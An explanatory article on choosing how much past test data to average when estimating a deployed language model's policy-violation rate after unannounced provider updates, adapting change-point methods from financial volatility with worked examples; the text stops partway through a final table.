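# Estimating a deployed model's current safety after unannounced updates: how to choose the longest stable window of past data

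## Why does the choice of past data matter after a silent update?

Most people who use a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, don't have a copy of it. A company (the provider) runs the model on its own computers, and users send text to an endpoint, the address at which the provider serves one named model. The provider can change the model behind that address at any time, so someone estimating how safely the model behaves today may have old measurements of a model that has since been replaced. Discarding all the old measurements wastes data, often most of the data there is, but keeping them all risks averaging over two different models. Statisticians who study the volatility of financial prices (how strongly they fluctuate) met the same problem. One of their solutions is to average over the longest stretch of data, ending today, in which a test finds no change.

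### Safety metrics as averages

A safety metric is a number that summarises safety-relevant behaviour. The simplest kind comes from yes-or-no outcomes. A tester sends the model a prompt, and a grader (a person, a rule or another model) scores the response 1 if it breaks a stated policy and 0 if it does not. The average of these scores is the share of test responses that broke the policy. It estimates the violation rate, which is the probability that a response to a prompt of that kind breaks the policy.

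OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety report on an August release of ChatGPT models, includes a real metric of this type, but gives the share of responses that do not break policy rather than the share that do. For an earlier model, GPT-5.5 Instant, the score on prompts about violent wrongdoing was 0.913 for the original version, 0.959 after an update in May and 0.967 after another in June. The corresponding violation rates are 8.7%, 4.1% and 3.3%, so two updates under one product name cut the rate by more than half. On hateful content, the rate rose from zero to 3.5% with the June update. That rise is weak evidence, because the scores for that category are consistent with a set of 57 prompts, in which case 3.5% is two responses. None of these rates describes ordinary traffic, since OpenAI built the test from deliberately difficult prompts and ran it without the live product's extra safeguards,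 but they give an idea of how far an update can move a metric.

### Changes that nobody announces

OpenAI named and dated those updates, so a tester can split the data at those dates. A silent update is a change to a served model, or to the system that serves it, that the provider does not announce to the people measuring it. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) uses a slightly narrower definition, which covers only changes that materially affect what users see and are not publicly disclosed. A silent update need not change the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. A provider can rewrite the system prompt (standing instructions sent to the model with the user's text), adjust a separate filter that blocks harmful output, or route some requests to a different model. Any of these can change the violation rate without changing the endpoint's name. *Test Before You Deploy*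 (Chishti and Oyinloye, 2026) lists safety constraints among the things that such updates can make worse.

Providers sometimes announce changes to the model behind a fixed name. Google offers a "latest" name for its Gemini models that switches to each new release, and gives two weeks' notice by email. The difficulty is with unannounced changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) flagged 37 suspected ones across 189 endpoints.

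Outsiders can seldom tell from public records whether a model was updated, let alone when. Abraham and Bucknall checked nine providers and found that all of them offer dated or otherwise versioned model names. Only two publish a central list of which fixed version each general-purpose name currently points to, and none gives outsiders a way to verify that the model answering their requests is the one in its published safety evaluation. Even a dated name is only the provider's claim about which version is running. Published scores can't replace fresh measurement either. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes that launch scores reflect the versions tested at the time and that later versions of the same model may score differently.

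The tester has a record of daily results but no reliable record of when the model changed, and must still decide how much of the daily results to use.

### Windows and stability

A window is the stretch of data, ending today, that the tester averages to estimate the current rate. It can be one day long or cover the whole record.

Data are stationary if their probability distribution stays the same over time. For yes-or-no outcomes, this means that the violation rate stays fixed and the outcomes are always related to one another in the same way. A change point is a time when the distribution changes abruptly, as it might when a provider replaces one model with another.

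Strict stationarity over a long period is a strong assumption for any real system, and the methods described here assume less. Spokoiny (2009), in *Multiscale local change point detection with applications to value-at-risk*, assumes only that before every moment there is some window of history over which a constant approximates the quantity of interest well. Data in such a window are locally homogeneous, meaning that one fixed rate describes them well. How close to constant the data must be depends on how much data the window holds, and the next calculation shows why.

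### The trade-off between noise and bias

Suppose first that nothing has changed, and every response in the window breaks the policy with the same probability p. A single outcome x is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Its mean is p, and since x² = x, its variance is p − p² = p(1 − p). The average of n independent outcomes has that variance divided by n. The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth:

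standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting the standard error beside evaluation scores, treating the test questions as random draws from a much larger population of possible questions. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of data points, so halving it takes four times the data, which is why a long window helps.

The formula is valid only if the outcomes are independent. On one reading-comprehension test, where many questions share a passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the naive one. Repeated answers to the same question are not independent either, so sending the same 200 prompts every day for two months does not give 12,000 independent observations. The example below therefore uses fresh prompts each day.

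Now suppose the window reaches back past a change. It holds a responses from after the change, when the rate is p_new, and b responses from before it, when the rate was p_old, with n = a + b. The expected average is (a·p_new + b·p_old)/n. Subtracting today's true rate, p_new, leaves

bias = (b/n) × (p_old − p_new)

Bias is the gap between a window's expected average and today's true rate. It depends on the size of the change and on the share of the window's data that comes from before the update. So a tester who sends ten times as many prompts every day will cut the standard error to about a third but leave the bias unchanged.

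The expected squared error of the estimate equals its squared bias plus its variance. The square root of that sum, the root-mean-square error, measures how far off a window's estimate typically is. *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Han, Huang and Wang, 2024) gives a related bound. With high probability, a window's error is at most the largest gap between today's mean and the mean in any period inside the window, plus a term for sampling noise. The paper considers a fixed model in a changing world, but the same mathematics applies when a silent update changes the model instead.

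### The running example

A tester sends 200 freshly drawn prompts a day to one endpoint and has 60 days of results. For the first 50 days, the true violation rate was 2%. Then the provider silently updated the model, and for the last 10 days, including today, the rate has been 4%. The tester doesn't know about the update or either true rate. The figures below are calculated from expected counts, so they exclude random sampling variation.

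| Window | Prompts | Expected violations | Expected estimate | Standard error (points) | Bias (points) | Root-mean-square error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today only | 200 | 8 | 4.00% | 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 |
| Last 5 days | 1,000 | 40 | 4.00% | 0.62 | 0 | 0.62 |
| Last 10 days | 2,000 | 80 | 4.00% | 0.44 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Last 20 days | 4,000 | 120 | 3.00% | 0.27 | −1.00 | 1.04 |
| Last 30 days | 6,000 | 160 | 2.67% | 0.21 | −1.33 | 1.35 |
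| All 60 days | 12,000 | 280 | 2.33% | 0.14 | −1.67 | 1.67 |

An estimate from today's data alone is unbiased but too imprecise to be much use. Its 95% confidence interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, runs from 1.3% to 6.7%, which is too wide to distinguish the new rate from the old one. Using the last 10 days of data narrows the interval to between 3.1% and 4.9%, which is precise enough to act on.

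Of all the windows in the table, the full record has the smallest standard error but the largest actual error, larger even than that of a single day of 200 prompts. Its standard error is a tenth of today's, and its interval runs from 2.1% to 2.6%, but the true rate is 4%, about twelve standard errors above the estimate. The standard error doesn't reveal this because its formula measures only scatter around the window's own average, not how far that average is from the current rate. The mistake is also in the dangerous direction here, since the tester reports that the model is a little worse than it used to be when its violation rate has doubled.

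The tester can't easily spot the jump from the daily counts. The average rises from 4 violations a day to 8, but even at the old rate, chance alone produces 8 or more on about one day in twenty. The tester has probably seen two or three such days before the update, so the jump becomes noticeable only after a run of high days, some time after the update.

The right window also depends on the size of the change. Suppose the update had moved the rate from 2% to only 2.1%. The last 10 days would still give an unbiased estimate, with a standard error of 0.32 points. Using all 60 days would add a bias of 0.08 points but reduce the standard error to 0.13, for a root-mean-square error of 0.15, less than half that of the 10-day estimate. The tester therefore does better to average across the change point, even though the data are not stationary. In practice, local homogeneity means that old data are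 worth keeping as long as the bias they add is small relative to the noise they remove.

### Has it changed, when did it change, and what is the rate now?

These questions have different answers and different uses, but they are easy to confuse because they all start from the same stream of results.

*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) describes how to monitor a model for changes. A detector computes a statistic from the scores as they arrive and raises an alarm when the statistic crosses a threshold. The designer sets the threshold to keep false alarms rare without delaying detection too long. An alarm is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't provide an estimate of the new violation rate. If it comes two days after an update, the tester has 400 responses from after the update, which give a standard error of about one percentage point. Some changes also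 have no bearing on safety. The test that Chauvin and colleagues use tracks the probabilities a model assigns to its next fragment of text, and it can react to new hardware as well as to a retrained model. If the violation rate stayed the same after such a change, the older data are still good.

Dating the change is a separate inference problem. *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization* (2025) gives methods for building, after a detector has raised an alarm, a set of candidate dates that contains the true one with a chosen probability. An investigator who wants to know which users received the altered model needs such a set, but a tester who wants only the current rate needs much less precision about the date. In the running example, the correct ten-day window has an error of 0.44 points. Placing the change a day too late leaves nine days and an error of 0.46, and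 placing it a day too early leaves eleven days and an error of 0.45. Placing it two weeks too early gives a 24-day window and raises the error to about 1.2 points.

The goal here is to estimate the current rate. Han and colleagues also distinguish their problem from change-point detection, which typically assumes a small number of abrupt changes. They let the distribution shift in every period and by any amount, and judge a method only by how close its estimate comes to the current mean. They also point out that a tester can't compute the best window from the formulas above, because both parts of the error depend on the true rates on past days, which the tester doesn't know. Choosing the ten-day window in the table required knowing that the rate had doubled ten days ago, but the tester has only sixty daily counts.

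## How does the procedure find the longest stable window?

The procedure compares the averages of windows of different lengths. A window that includes data from before a large change should have a noticeably different average from a short window that doesn't. If the averages over the last 1, 2, 4 and 8 days agree to within sampling noise and the 16-day average does not, the model probably changed more than eight days ago. The main difficulty is deciding how large a difference must be to count as evidence of a change.

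### From Lepski's rule to exchange rates

Oleg Lepski proposed a rule of this kind in 1990. Spokoiny and Vial (2009), in *Parameter tuning in pointwise adaptation using a propagation approach*, describe it for any set of estimates ordered from the noisiest to the least noisy. The rule starts with the noisiest estimate, which should have little bias, and moves along the list as long as each new estimate falls inside the confidence intervals around all the earlier ones. It selects the last estimate that passes. The proofs that the rule works well assume wide intervals, but Spokoiny and Vial report that these smooth the data too much in practice. A tester who used them to choose a window would keep too much old data.

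*Estimation of a function with discontinuities via local polynomial fit* (Spokoiny, 1998) adapts the choice of window to functions that jump. Outside a short stretch around each jump, the estimate is about as accurate as it would be if the jump's location were known.

Mercurio and Spokoiny (2004), in *Statistical inference for time-inhomogeneous volatility models*, then applied the idea to exchange rates. They model each day's return (the change in the logarithm of the price) as a volatility level multiplied by standard normal noise, and assume only that the level was nearly constant over some recent window. Their candidate windows grow by ten days at a time. The method splits each candidate at ten-day intervals and, for each split, compares the averages of the recent and older parts. It rejects the candidate if any difference exceeds λ times its estimated standard deviation, using the same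 threshold λ for all windows.

Mercurio and Spokoiny set the threshold λ by simulating data with constant volatility. In the version they prefer, which averages the square roots of absolute returns, a threshold of 2.40 rejects a stable 40-day window 5% of the time. An 80-day window needs 2.74 to keep the same rate, because it involves more comparisons and each one can produce a false alarm.

The method was tested on nine daily exchange rates against the US dollar, from January 1990 to April 2000. The benchmark was GARCH(1,1), a standard model in which each day's variance depends on the previous day's variance and squared return. It was refitted every day to the latest 350 observations. The adaptive window had a smaller one-day forecast error for all nine currencies, by about 1.5% (Swiss franc) to 12% (New Zealand dollar).

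A single threshold does not account for how much precision a tester loses to a false alarm. Wrongly stopping at 10 days loses far more precision than wrongly stopping at 80. The 2009 procedure therefore has a separate critical value for each window length.

### The 2009 procedure

Spokoiny calls it the local change-point procedure (LCP). It has five steps:

1. Fix a list of window lengths, each a roughly constant multiple of the one before, and all ending today. Spokoiny's simulations use 5, 7, 10, 13, 16, 20 and so on up to 92 observations, a growth rate of about 1.25.
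2. Accept the shortest window without a test.
3. Take the next window on the list and search the stretch that it adds for a change point. For each possible date in that stretch, split the next larger window at that date and compute a statistic, T, that measures how different the two parts are.
4. If the largest T is no greater than the critical value for this step, accept the window and return to step 3. Otherwise stop.
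5. Average the data in the last accepted window.

Step 3 uses data from the next larger window because there would otherwise be almost no older data for detecting a change near the oldest end of the tested window. It searches only the dates newly added to the tested window because earlier steps have already checked the more recent ones.

The procedure stops at the first rejection. Čížek, Härdle and Spokoiny, in *Adaptive pointwise estimation in time-inhomogeneous conditional heteroscedasticity models*, contrast this with methods that try to locate every change in a series. Someone who wants today's value needs to find only the most recent change. The split with the largest T also gives an estimate of when that change happened, but the procedure uses the last accepted window instead, which is usually somewhat shorter than a window cut at that split.

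### The test statistic

The statistic measures how much better two rates fit the data than one. Suppose a split puts N₁ responses in the recent part, where a share p₁ broke the policy, and N₂ in the older part, where the share is p₂. The pooled share is p = (N₁p₁ + N₂p₂)/(N₁ + N₂).

If the true rate is q, the log-likelihood of v violations in N independent responses is v ln q + (N − v) ln(1 − q), leaving out a constant that doesn't depend on q. This is largest when q equals the observed share, v/N. T is the largest log-likelihood with a separate rate for each part minus the largest log-likelihood with one rate for both. The terms rearrange to

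T = N₁K(p₁, p) + N₂K(p₂, p)

where, for yes-or-no data,

K(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

K is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two rates are equal and grows as they move apart. If a part contains no violations, the term with q = 0 counts as zero. Written out in terms of the violation counts v₁ and v₂, the statistic is

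T = v₁ ln(p₁/p) + (N₁ − v₁) ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p)) + v₂ ln(p₂/p) + (N₂ − v₂) ln((1 − p₂)/(1 − p))

A value of 5 means that the best pair of rates makes the data e⁵, or about 148, times as probable as the best single rate. Two rates always fit at least as well as one, so T is never negative. It is usually a little above zero even when nothing has changed. When the shares are close together, T is approximately half the square of the z-statistic for comparing two proportions, so T = 5 corresponds to a difference of about 3.2 standard errors. A rise and a fall in the violation rate affect T in the same way.

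Spokoiny's version has the same form but uses a different divergence K. Its data are squared returns, θ is the variance of the returns, and K(θ′, θ) = ½(θ′/θ − 1 − ln(θ′/θ)). Replacing this K with the one for yes-or-no data gives a version for violation rates. The algebra is simple, but the change affects the critical values, as explained below.

### A run on the sixty-day record

In the running example, the tester has 200 responses a day for 60 days, and the violation rate rose from 2% to 4% ten days ago. The example uses windows of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 60 days, allows splits only between days, and sets an illustrative critical value of 5 at every step. The values of T below come from expected counts, so they leave out random variation.

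| Window tested | Splits searched (days back) | Window used for the comparison | Largest T | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | none | none | none | Accepted without a test |
| 2 days | 2 | 4 days | 0 | Accepted |
| 4 days | 3 to 4 | 8 days | 0 | Accepted |
| 8 days | 5 to 8 | 16 days | 2.89, at day 8 | Accepted |
| 16 days | 9 to 16 | 32 days | 10.05, at day 10 | Rejected |

The first two tests involve only data from after the update, so both parts of every split have an expected share of 4%. The test of the 8-day window reaches back 16 days. At the day-8 split, the recent part has 64 violations in 1,600 responses, or 4%. The older part has two days at the new rate and six at the old, which makes 40 violations in 1,600, or 2.5%. The pooled share is 3.25%, and

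T = 1,600 × K(0.04, 0.0325) + 1,600 × K(0.025, 0.0325) = 1.34 + 1.55 = 2.89

The difference is real but isn't large enough to reject the window. At the next step, the day-10 split separates the two rates exactly. There are 80 violations in 2,000 recent responses and 88 in 4,400 older ones, a pooled share of 2.625%, and

T = 2,000 × K(0.04, 0.02625) + 4,400 × K(0.02, 0.02625) = 6.39 + 3.66 = 10.05

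The procedure stops and averages the last 8 days, which gives a violation rate of 4% with a standard error of 0.49 percentage points. The ideal ten-day window has a standard error of 0.44 points, so not knowing the date of the update increased the standard error by only about 0.05 points. Any critical value between 2.89 and 10.05 at the last two steps would have given the same answer. With this list of windows, the procedure could never have accepted more than 32 days, because the 60-day window would have served only as the comparison for the 32-day test.

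Real counts vary around these expected values. Under a normal approximation, T exceeds 5 at the day-8 split in about one run in five, and the procedure then falls back to four days of data. T stays below 5 at the day-10 split in about one run in ten. In those runs, T may still exceed 5 at a neighbouring split, but if it doesn't, the accepted window includes six days of results from the old model.

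A larger change can lead to a shorter window. Suppose the update had tripled the rate to 6%. In the test of the 8-day window, the recent share would be 6% and the older share 3%, and T would be about 8.5. The procedure would reject the 8-day window, even though all of its data come from the current model, because the comparison window includes data from before the update. It would keep 4 days, and the standard error would be 0.84 points instead of 0.59. In Spokoiny's theory, the guarantee that a window will be accepted with high probability applies only if the next larger window is also free of change.

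If a stable stretch is long enough to include several of the listed windows, and no false alarm occurs, the procedure keeps at least 1/a² of the stretch, where a is the growth rate. That minimum is 25% when each window is twice as long as the one before and 64% when it is 1.25 times as long, which favors a slow growth rate. However, slower growth requires more steps, each with its own critical value to simulate. Spokoiny reports very similar results for growth rates between 1.1 and 1.3.

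### Setting the critical values

When nothing has changed, the longest window is the best one, and every rejection is a false alarm that leaves the tester with a noisier estimate. Spokoiny limits how much these false alarms worsen the estimate, whereas ordinary hypothesis tests limit how often they happen.

Let p̃ₖ be the average over the whole of window k, and p̂ₖ the procedure's own estimate after k steps, which is the average over the last window it has accepted by then. Without a false alarm the two are equal. The critical values must be large enough that, in data with no change,

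E|NₖK(p̃ₖ, p̂ₖ)|ʳ ≤ αRᵣ for every k

Here E is the expected value, Nₖ is the number of observations in window k, and Rᵣ bounds the same kind of loss for the full-window average p̃ₖ, measured against the true rate. The left side is the loss that false alarms add, and α limits it to a fraction of the loss that ordinary sampling noise may cause. Spokoiny calls this the "propagation" condition because it makes the accepted window keep growing through stable data.

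This condition gives more weight to early false alarms, which leave the tester with less data. Suppose the violation rate is constant and the full window is 32 days long. NₖK averages about 0.5 if a false alarm leaves 16 days of data, and about 15.5 if it leaves only one. Both figures ignore the fact that false alarms tend to happen when the recent data are unusual. The setting r controls how much this difference matters. With r = 1, the early false alarm weighs 31 times as much as the late one, and with r = ½, between five and six times as much. As r approaches zero, all false alarms count equally, and α becomes a limit on their probability.

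The condition alone doesn't determine the critical values, so Spokoiny fixes them in order. The tester simulates many unchanged series and finds the smallest first critical value for which false alarms at that step use no more than 1/K of the total allowance, where K is the number of steps. With that value fixed, the tester finds the second in the same way, then the third. The tester chooses the smallest value each time because a larger one would miss more real changes. The tester can do this in advance and then use the same critical values every day.

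Čížek and colleagues give simulated values for a constant-volatility model, with windows of 10 to 570 observations. They use ρ for the setting that Spokoiny calls α.

| r | ρ | Critical value at 10 observations | Critical value at 570 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 16.3 | 7.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 15.4 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 14.9 | 4.5 |
| ½ | 0.5 | 10.7 | 7.1 |
| ½ | 1 | 8.9 | 5.5 |
| ½ | 1.5 | 7.7 | 4.6 |

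The critical values fall as the window grows, so the procedure requires much stronger evidence to stop early than late. Raising r from ½ to 1 increases the values for short windows by more than half and hardly affects those for long ones. Raising ρ lowers the critical values for all windows.

Neither setting has a correct value. Spokoiny uses α = 0.2 and r = ½ for volatility, says the choice is subjective, and reports very similar results for α between 0.1 and 1. Čížek and colleagues use 1 for both by default, and suggest choosing the pair that would have forecast past data best. This is harder to do for a safety metric, because a tester who sees few updates has little evidence for judging the settings, and may care more about missing a rise in violations than about average forecast error.

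The value of 5 in the worked example did not come from such a simulation, but a rough calculation shows that it is plausible. If nothing has changed, the chance that T exceeds 5 at any given split is about 0.16% under the standard large-sample approximation. The example has 31 possible splits, so the chance of at least one false alarm is at most about 5%. However, this calculation counts all false alarms equally, unlike the propagation condition with r above zero.

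### Why the violation rate affects the critical values

Spokoiny proves that when volatility is constant, the distribution of T is the same at every level of volatility. Doubling the variance doubles every squared return in distribution, which doubles the averages on both sides of a split. The divergence K depends only on the ratio of those averages, so the factor of two cancels. A currency trader can therefore simulate critical values once, with the variance set to 1, and use them for any currency, provided the model of the noise is right.

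Violation rates do not have this property, because each outcome is either 0 or 1, and doubling a rate from 2% to 4% does not double each outcome. The yes-or-no version of K depends on both rates, not just their ratio. When violations are rare, T can take only a few distinct values.

In the test of the 2-day window, a critical value of 5 is reasonable if the true violation rate is a constant 2%, but it practically rules out a rejection if the rate is a constant 0.1%. The test compares two days with the two before, or 400 responses with another 400. At 2%, the tester expects 16 violations in total, and T exceeds 5 by chance about once in 500 tests. At 0.1%, the tester expects 0.8 violations. Even when every violation falls on the same side of the split, each adds only about 0.7 to T, so it takes at least eight of them to exceed 5. The chance of that is below one in ten million.

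A tester therefore has to simulate the critical values at plausible violation rates, but the true rate is what the tester is trying to estimate. Čížek and colleagues had the same problem when they extended the procedure to GARCH models. At 10 observations, their critical values range from 14.5 to 88.6 depending on the model's parameters. They recommend using the largest of the critical values for the parameters that the data suggest, and report that the procedure is not overly sensitive to this choice.

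That advice limits false alarms, but it can delay detection when a model is very safe. With critical values large enough for a 5% violation rate, the procedure might not detect a change from 0.1% to 0.5% until many days of data had accumulated. Until then, it would keep including the old model's data in its average, which is the error it was meant to prevent. Simulating a narrower range of rates reduces the problem. If there has been one change, the average over the full record is a natural centre for that range because it lies between the old rate and the new one. In the running example, this average is 2.33%, and simulations at 2%, 3% and 4% would cover both true rates.

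The critical values can also come from the data themselves. *Locally Adaptive Modeling of Unconditional Heteroskedasticity* (Fengler, Jäger and Okhrin, 2025) studies likelihood-ratio tests for local changes in variance, and work in this area now often uses a multiplier bootstrap. The bootstrap gives the observations random weights, recomputes the statistic many times, and sets the threshold from the spread of the results. It doesn't require assuming a violation rate. However, it is unlikely to help most where violations are rarest, because a window with only two or three violations leaves very little to reweight.

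### Spokoiny's simulations

Spokoiny tested the procedure on artificial series in which the variance jumped by a factor of 3, 2 or 1.75, with 1,000 simulated runs for each. After the largest jumps, it performed about as well as if the date of the change had been known. Smaller jumps were harder to detect, but the estimates remained fairly accurate, as expected when a change is too small to add much bias. For the threefold jump, the procedure also had less bias and variance than the 2004 method, especially just after a change.

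These results don't carry over directly to violation rates, because one test response provides less evidence of a doubling than one day's return. K is about 0.153 per squared return when the variance doubles, but about 0.0079 per response when the violation rate doubles from 2% to 4%. One return therefore provides about as much evidence as 19 responses, and Spokoiny's longest window of 92 returns corresponds to roughly 1,800 responses, or nine days of testing in the running example.

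Spokoiny also repeated the simulations with noise from a t-distribution with five degrees of freedom, which produces extreme values more often than the normal distribution does. The critical values were still the ones calculated for normal noise. The procedure detected jumps as well as before, but it rejected stable windows more often, and its estimates varied more.

Yes-or-no outcomes can't have heavy tails, but they can still break the assumptions behind the critical values by occurring in clusters. Miller found a true standard error about three times the naive one on the reading-comprehension test, so the true variance was about nine times the naive variance. If both parts of a split had that much clustering, T would be about nine times too large on average when nothing had changed, and critical values simulated with independent responses would produce frequent false alarms. A tester with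 clustered prompts would have to simulate the clusters too.

### Results on exchange rates

For real data, Spokoiny used the same nine exchange rates and decade as the 2004 study, with 2,583 daily observations for each currency. The benchmark was again GARCH(1,1), this time refitted to the latest 1,000 observations. The comparison covered forecasts 1, 5 and 10 days ahead in six consecutive 250-day periods.

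The published table covers six of the nine currencies and compares the local change-point procedure with GARCH 108 times. The procedure had the smaller error in 78 of these comparisons. Its best result was an error 37% below GARCH's, for the New Zealand dollar in the last period, and its worst was 15% above, for the Canadian dollar in the fifth. It had the smaller error in every comparison in the third period, but in the fourth it did so only in the three for the Canadian dollar and in the one-day forecast for the Danish krone. The count of 78 overstates the evidence because the comparisons are far from independent: they share periods, and the currencies all trade against the US dollar.

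Spokoiny concludes that the procedure and GARCH are comparable overall. The procedure did clearly better when volatility was stable, and GARCH did slightly better when volatility varied a lot. This fits how they work, since a GARCH forecast responds to every new return, while the procedure treats volatility as constant within its window and shortens that window only when there is enough evidence of a change.

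Spokoiny also used the estimates to forecast value at risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a stated probability, here 1%. When the noise was assumed to be normal, actual one-day losses exceeded the forecast on 0.8% to 2.3% of days, depending on the currency, and on more than 1% of days for five of the six currencies reported. Replacing the normal distribution with the observed distribution of past returns, each divided by its estimated volatility, lowered the range to 0.1% to 0.8%. The new forecasts were therefore too cautious for every currency at one day and the 1% level, although Spokoiny describes their fit as almost perfect across the horizons studied. Both methods used the same volatility estimates, so the difference came entirely from the assumed shape of the noise.

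## How accurate is the estimate, and can it carry a confidence interval?

A tester never learns the true violation rate, whereas a currency forecaster can compare each forecast with the returns that follow. Any claim about the estimate's accuracy therefore has to come from theory. According to theory, the estimate is nearly as accurate as the best choice of window could make it. But a confidence interval is hard to give, because the data usually can't show how close the estimate is to the truth.

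The benchmark is the oracle window, the one that someone who knew the whole history of violation rates would choose. In the running example it is the last ten days, with a typical error of 0.44 percentage points. An oracle inequality compares a window chosen from the data with this ideal:

error of the chosen window ≤ C × min over k of [bias(k) + noise(k)]

The minimum runs over all candidate windows k, and bias(k) and noise(k) bound the two parts of each window's error. The inequality holds even though the tester doesn't know which window gives the minimum. Its weak point is the factor C. Theorists usually care about how fast the error shrinks as data accumulate, and that rate is the same whether C is 2 or 20.

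### The guarantee for the local change-point procedure

Spokoiny measures a window's bias by how easily the data could reveal it. Let pₜ be the true violation rate for response t, and let p be a single fixed rate. The modeling bias is

Δ(p) = Σ K(pₜ, p)

where the sum covers every response in the window and K is the divergence from the test statistic. The "small modeling bias" condition requires the expected value of this sum to be at most some constant D. When D is small, the true history and a constant rate produce data that are hard to tell apart, so an estimator that works on constant data must work almost as well on the real data.

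If the update in the running example had moved the rate from 2% to only 2.1%, each of the 10,000 older responses would add about 0.000025 to D, measured against today's rate, for a total of 0.25 over the full record. With the actual change to 4%, a 16-day window contains 1,200 older responses that add about 0.0063 each, for a total of 7.6. Spokoiny's bound on the loss is proportional to e^(D+1), which is about 3.5 for the smaller change and 5,400 for the larger one. The condition therefore allows the whole record after the smaller change but rules out even a 16-day window after the larger one.

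In the theorem, the oracle window is the longest one for which the next larger window also meets the condition. In the running example, the oracle window is only four days, although the procedure chose a better one of eight days.

The proof deals separately with what happens before and after the procedure reaches the oracle window. Let N be the number of responses in that window. With the other symbols as in the propagation condition,

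E log(1 + |N·K(p̃, p̂)|ʳ / (αRᵣ)) ≤ 1 + D

So the limit on false alarms, which the tester set by simulating constant data, still holds approximately when the rate is only nearly constant.

After that point the procedure may still accept windows that are too long, but a passed test limits how far the average can move. If the 8-day average is 4% and the critical value is 5, the procedure can accept the 8-day window only if the 16-day average lies between about 2.6% and 5.7%. This follows from the definition of the test, so it holds in every run. The limits tighten at later steps because the windows hold more data. If each window is twice as long as the last, the limits add up to at most about 3.4 times the first, which still rules out very little when the rate is 4%.

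Not knowing the best window multiplies the error by about √z, where z is the largest critical value from the oracle window onwards. With z = 5, this factor is about 2.2, before any other constants. Spokoiny calls this factor the "payment for adaptation" and shows that z need grow no faster than the logarithm of the amount of data. Lepski proved in 1990 that no method can avoid a logarithmic factor of this kind when the criterion is mean squared error. *Adaptive estimation of linear functionals under different performance measures* (Cai and Low, 2005) explains that an estimator can avoid the factor if the aim is to keep the error below a given size with a given probability, but that such an estimator does badly on mean squared error.

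None of this requires the rate to change abruptly. The modeling bias is a sum over responses, and a slow drift can produce the same sum as a small jump. The test looks for a jump, but a steady drift also makes the recent and older parts of a window differ, and Spokoiny cites earlier work showing that tests of this kind have power against smooth changes. If there was no jump, the oracle window is a compromise between noise and bias, and its oldest day does not mark a specific change.

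Spokoiny proved the theorem for volatility. The inequality used to prove the first half holds for any pair of probability distributions, so it also applies to violation rates. The second half assumes that the ratio between any two possible volatilities is bounded. The equivalent assumption for violation rates would require the rate to stay above some positive minimum.

The theorem can't provide a confidence interval either, because it bounds the expected logarithm of the loss, so an occasional loss can still be enormous. Even with D = 0, the inequality guarantees only that the scaled loss is below e²⁰, or about 485 million, with 95% probability.

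### A version for averages of bounded scores

The method of Han and colleagues fits safety metrics more directly. It covers averages of independent scores that lie in a fixed range, and makes no other assumption about their distribution. For a window of n responses with sample standard deviation s, the noise bound is

noise(k) = s√(2L/n) + 8ML/(3(n − 1)), with L = ln(2/δ′)

M is the width of the range, which is 1 for yes-or-no outcomes, and δ′ controls how often the bound may fail. The first term is a multiple of the ordinary standard error. The second allows for rare outcomes that the sample may have missed.

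The method estimates a window's bias by comparing its average with the averages of all the shorter windows inside it:

estimated bias(k) = max over i ≤ k of [|p̂ₖ − p̂ᵢ| − noise(k) − noise(i)], or zero if this is negative

Subtracting both noise bounds leaves only the part of the difference that noise can't explain. The method then chooses the window with the smallest sum of estimated bias and noise bound. Unlike the local change-point procedure, it considers every window length instead of stopping at the first sign of a change.

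Han and colleagues prove that, for t periods of data and δ′ = δ/(3t), the error is at most a logarithmic factor times the smallest sum of bias and noise across the possible windows, with probability at least 1 − δ. Bias is again the largest gap between today's rate and any rate inside the window.

The argument is short. Suppose all the noise bounds hold, and compare the chosen window with any other window k.

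- If the chosen window is longer than k, its average differs from k's by at most its own estimated bias plus the two noise bounds. Window k's average is in turn within its own bias and noise of the truth.
- If the chosen window is shorter than k, its true bias can't exceed k's, because k contains it.

In both cases, the chosen window has the smallest sum of estimated bias and noise, and the estimated bias is never more than twice the true bias. Adding up the terms shows that, for every window k, including the best one, the error is at most three times the bias plus the computed noise bound of that window.

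Han and colleagues tested the approach on two real datasets, using recent validation data to choose among candidate models. The results therefore show whether the window led to good choices, but don't directly measure the accuracy of an estimated rate. In the first test, the models estimated the weekly share of deep-learning papers among 118,883 machine-learning papers on the preprint server arXiv. The share drifted slowly over the 200 weeks, and each week had only five validation papers. In the second, the models predicted prices from 211,432 apartment sales in Dubai over 192 months, where the changes were more abrupt. The researchers compared the adaptive window with fixed windows of 1 to 256 periods.

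| Validation window | arXiv: mean excess error (thousandths) | Dubai: mean squared error of log price |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 2.4 | 0.071 |
| 1 period | 6.7 | 0.071 |
| 4 periods | 4.5 | 0.069 |
| 16 periods | 2.4 | 0.071 |
| 64 periods | 1.7 | 0.091 |
| 256 periods | 1.9 | 0.095 |

The adaptive window did better than the poorly chosen fixed windows on both datasets but was never the best. On the arXiv data, its excess error was about 40% higher than the 64-week window's. A fixed window of 16 periods matched the adaptive window on both datasets to the precision reported, although nobody could have known in advance that 16 was a good choice. The experiments also used δ′ = 0.1 and M = 0, which removes the second term of the noise bound. These settings are much less cautious than the theorem's.

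### What the constants do to a low violation rate

For the 60 days of the running example, setting δ = 0.05 gives δ′ = 0.05/180 and L = 8.88. The table shows the method's results on expected counts under both the theorem's settings and the experiments' settings, with bounds in percentage points.

| Window | Expected average | Noise bound (theorem) | Noise bound (experiments) | Estimated bias (experiments) |
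|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 days | 4.00% | 3.55 | 1.20 | 0 |
| 10 days | 4.00% | 3.03 | 1.07 | 0 |
| 20 days | 3.00% | 1.73 | 0.66 | 0 |
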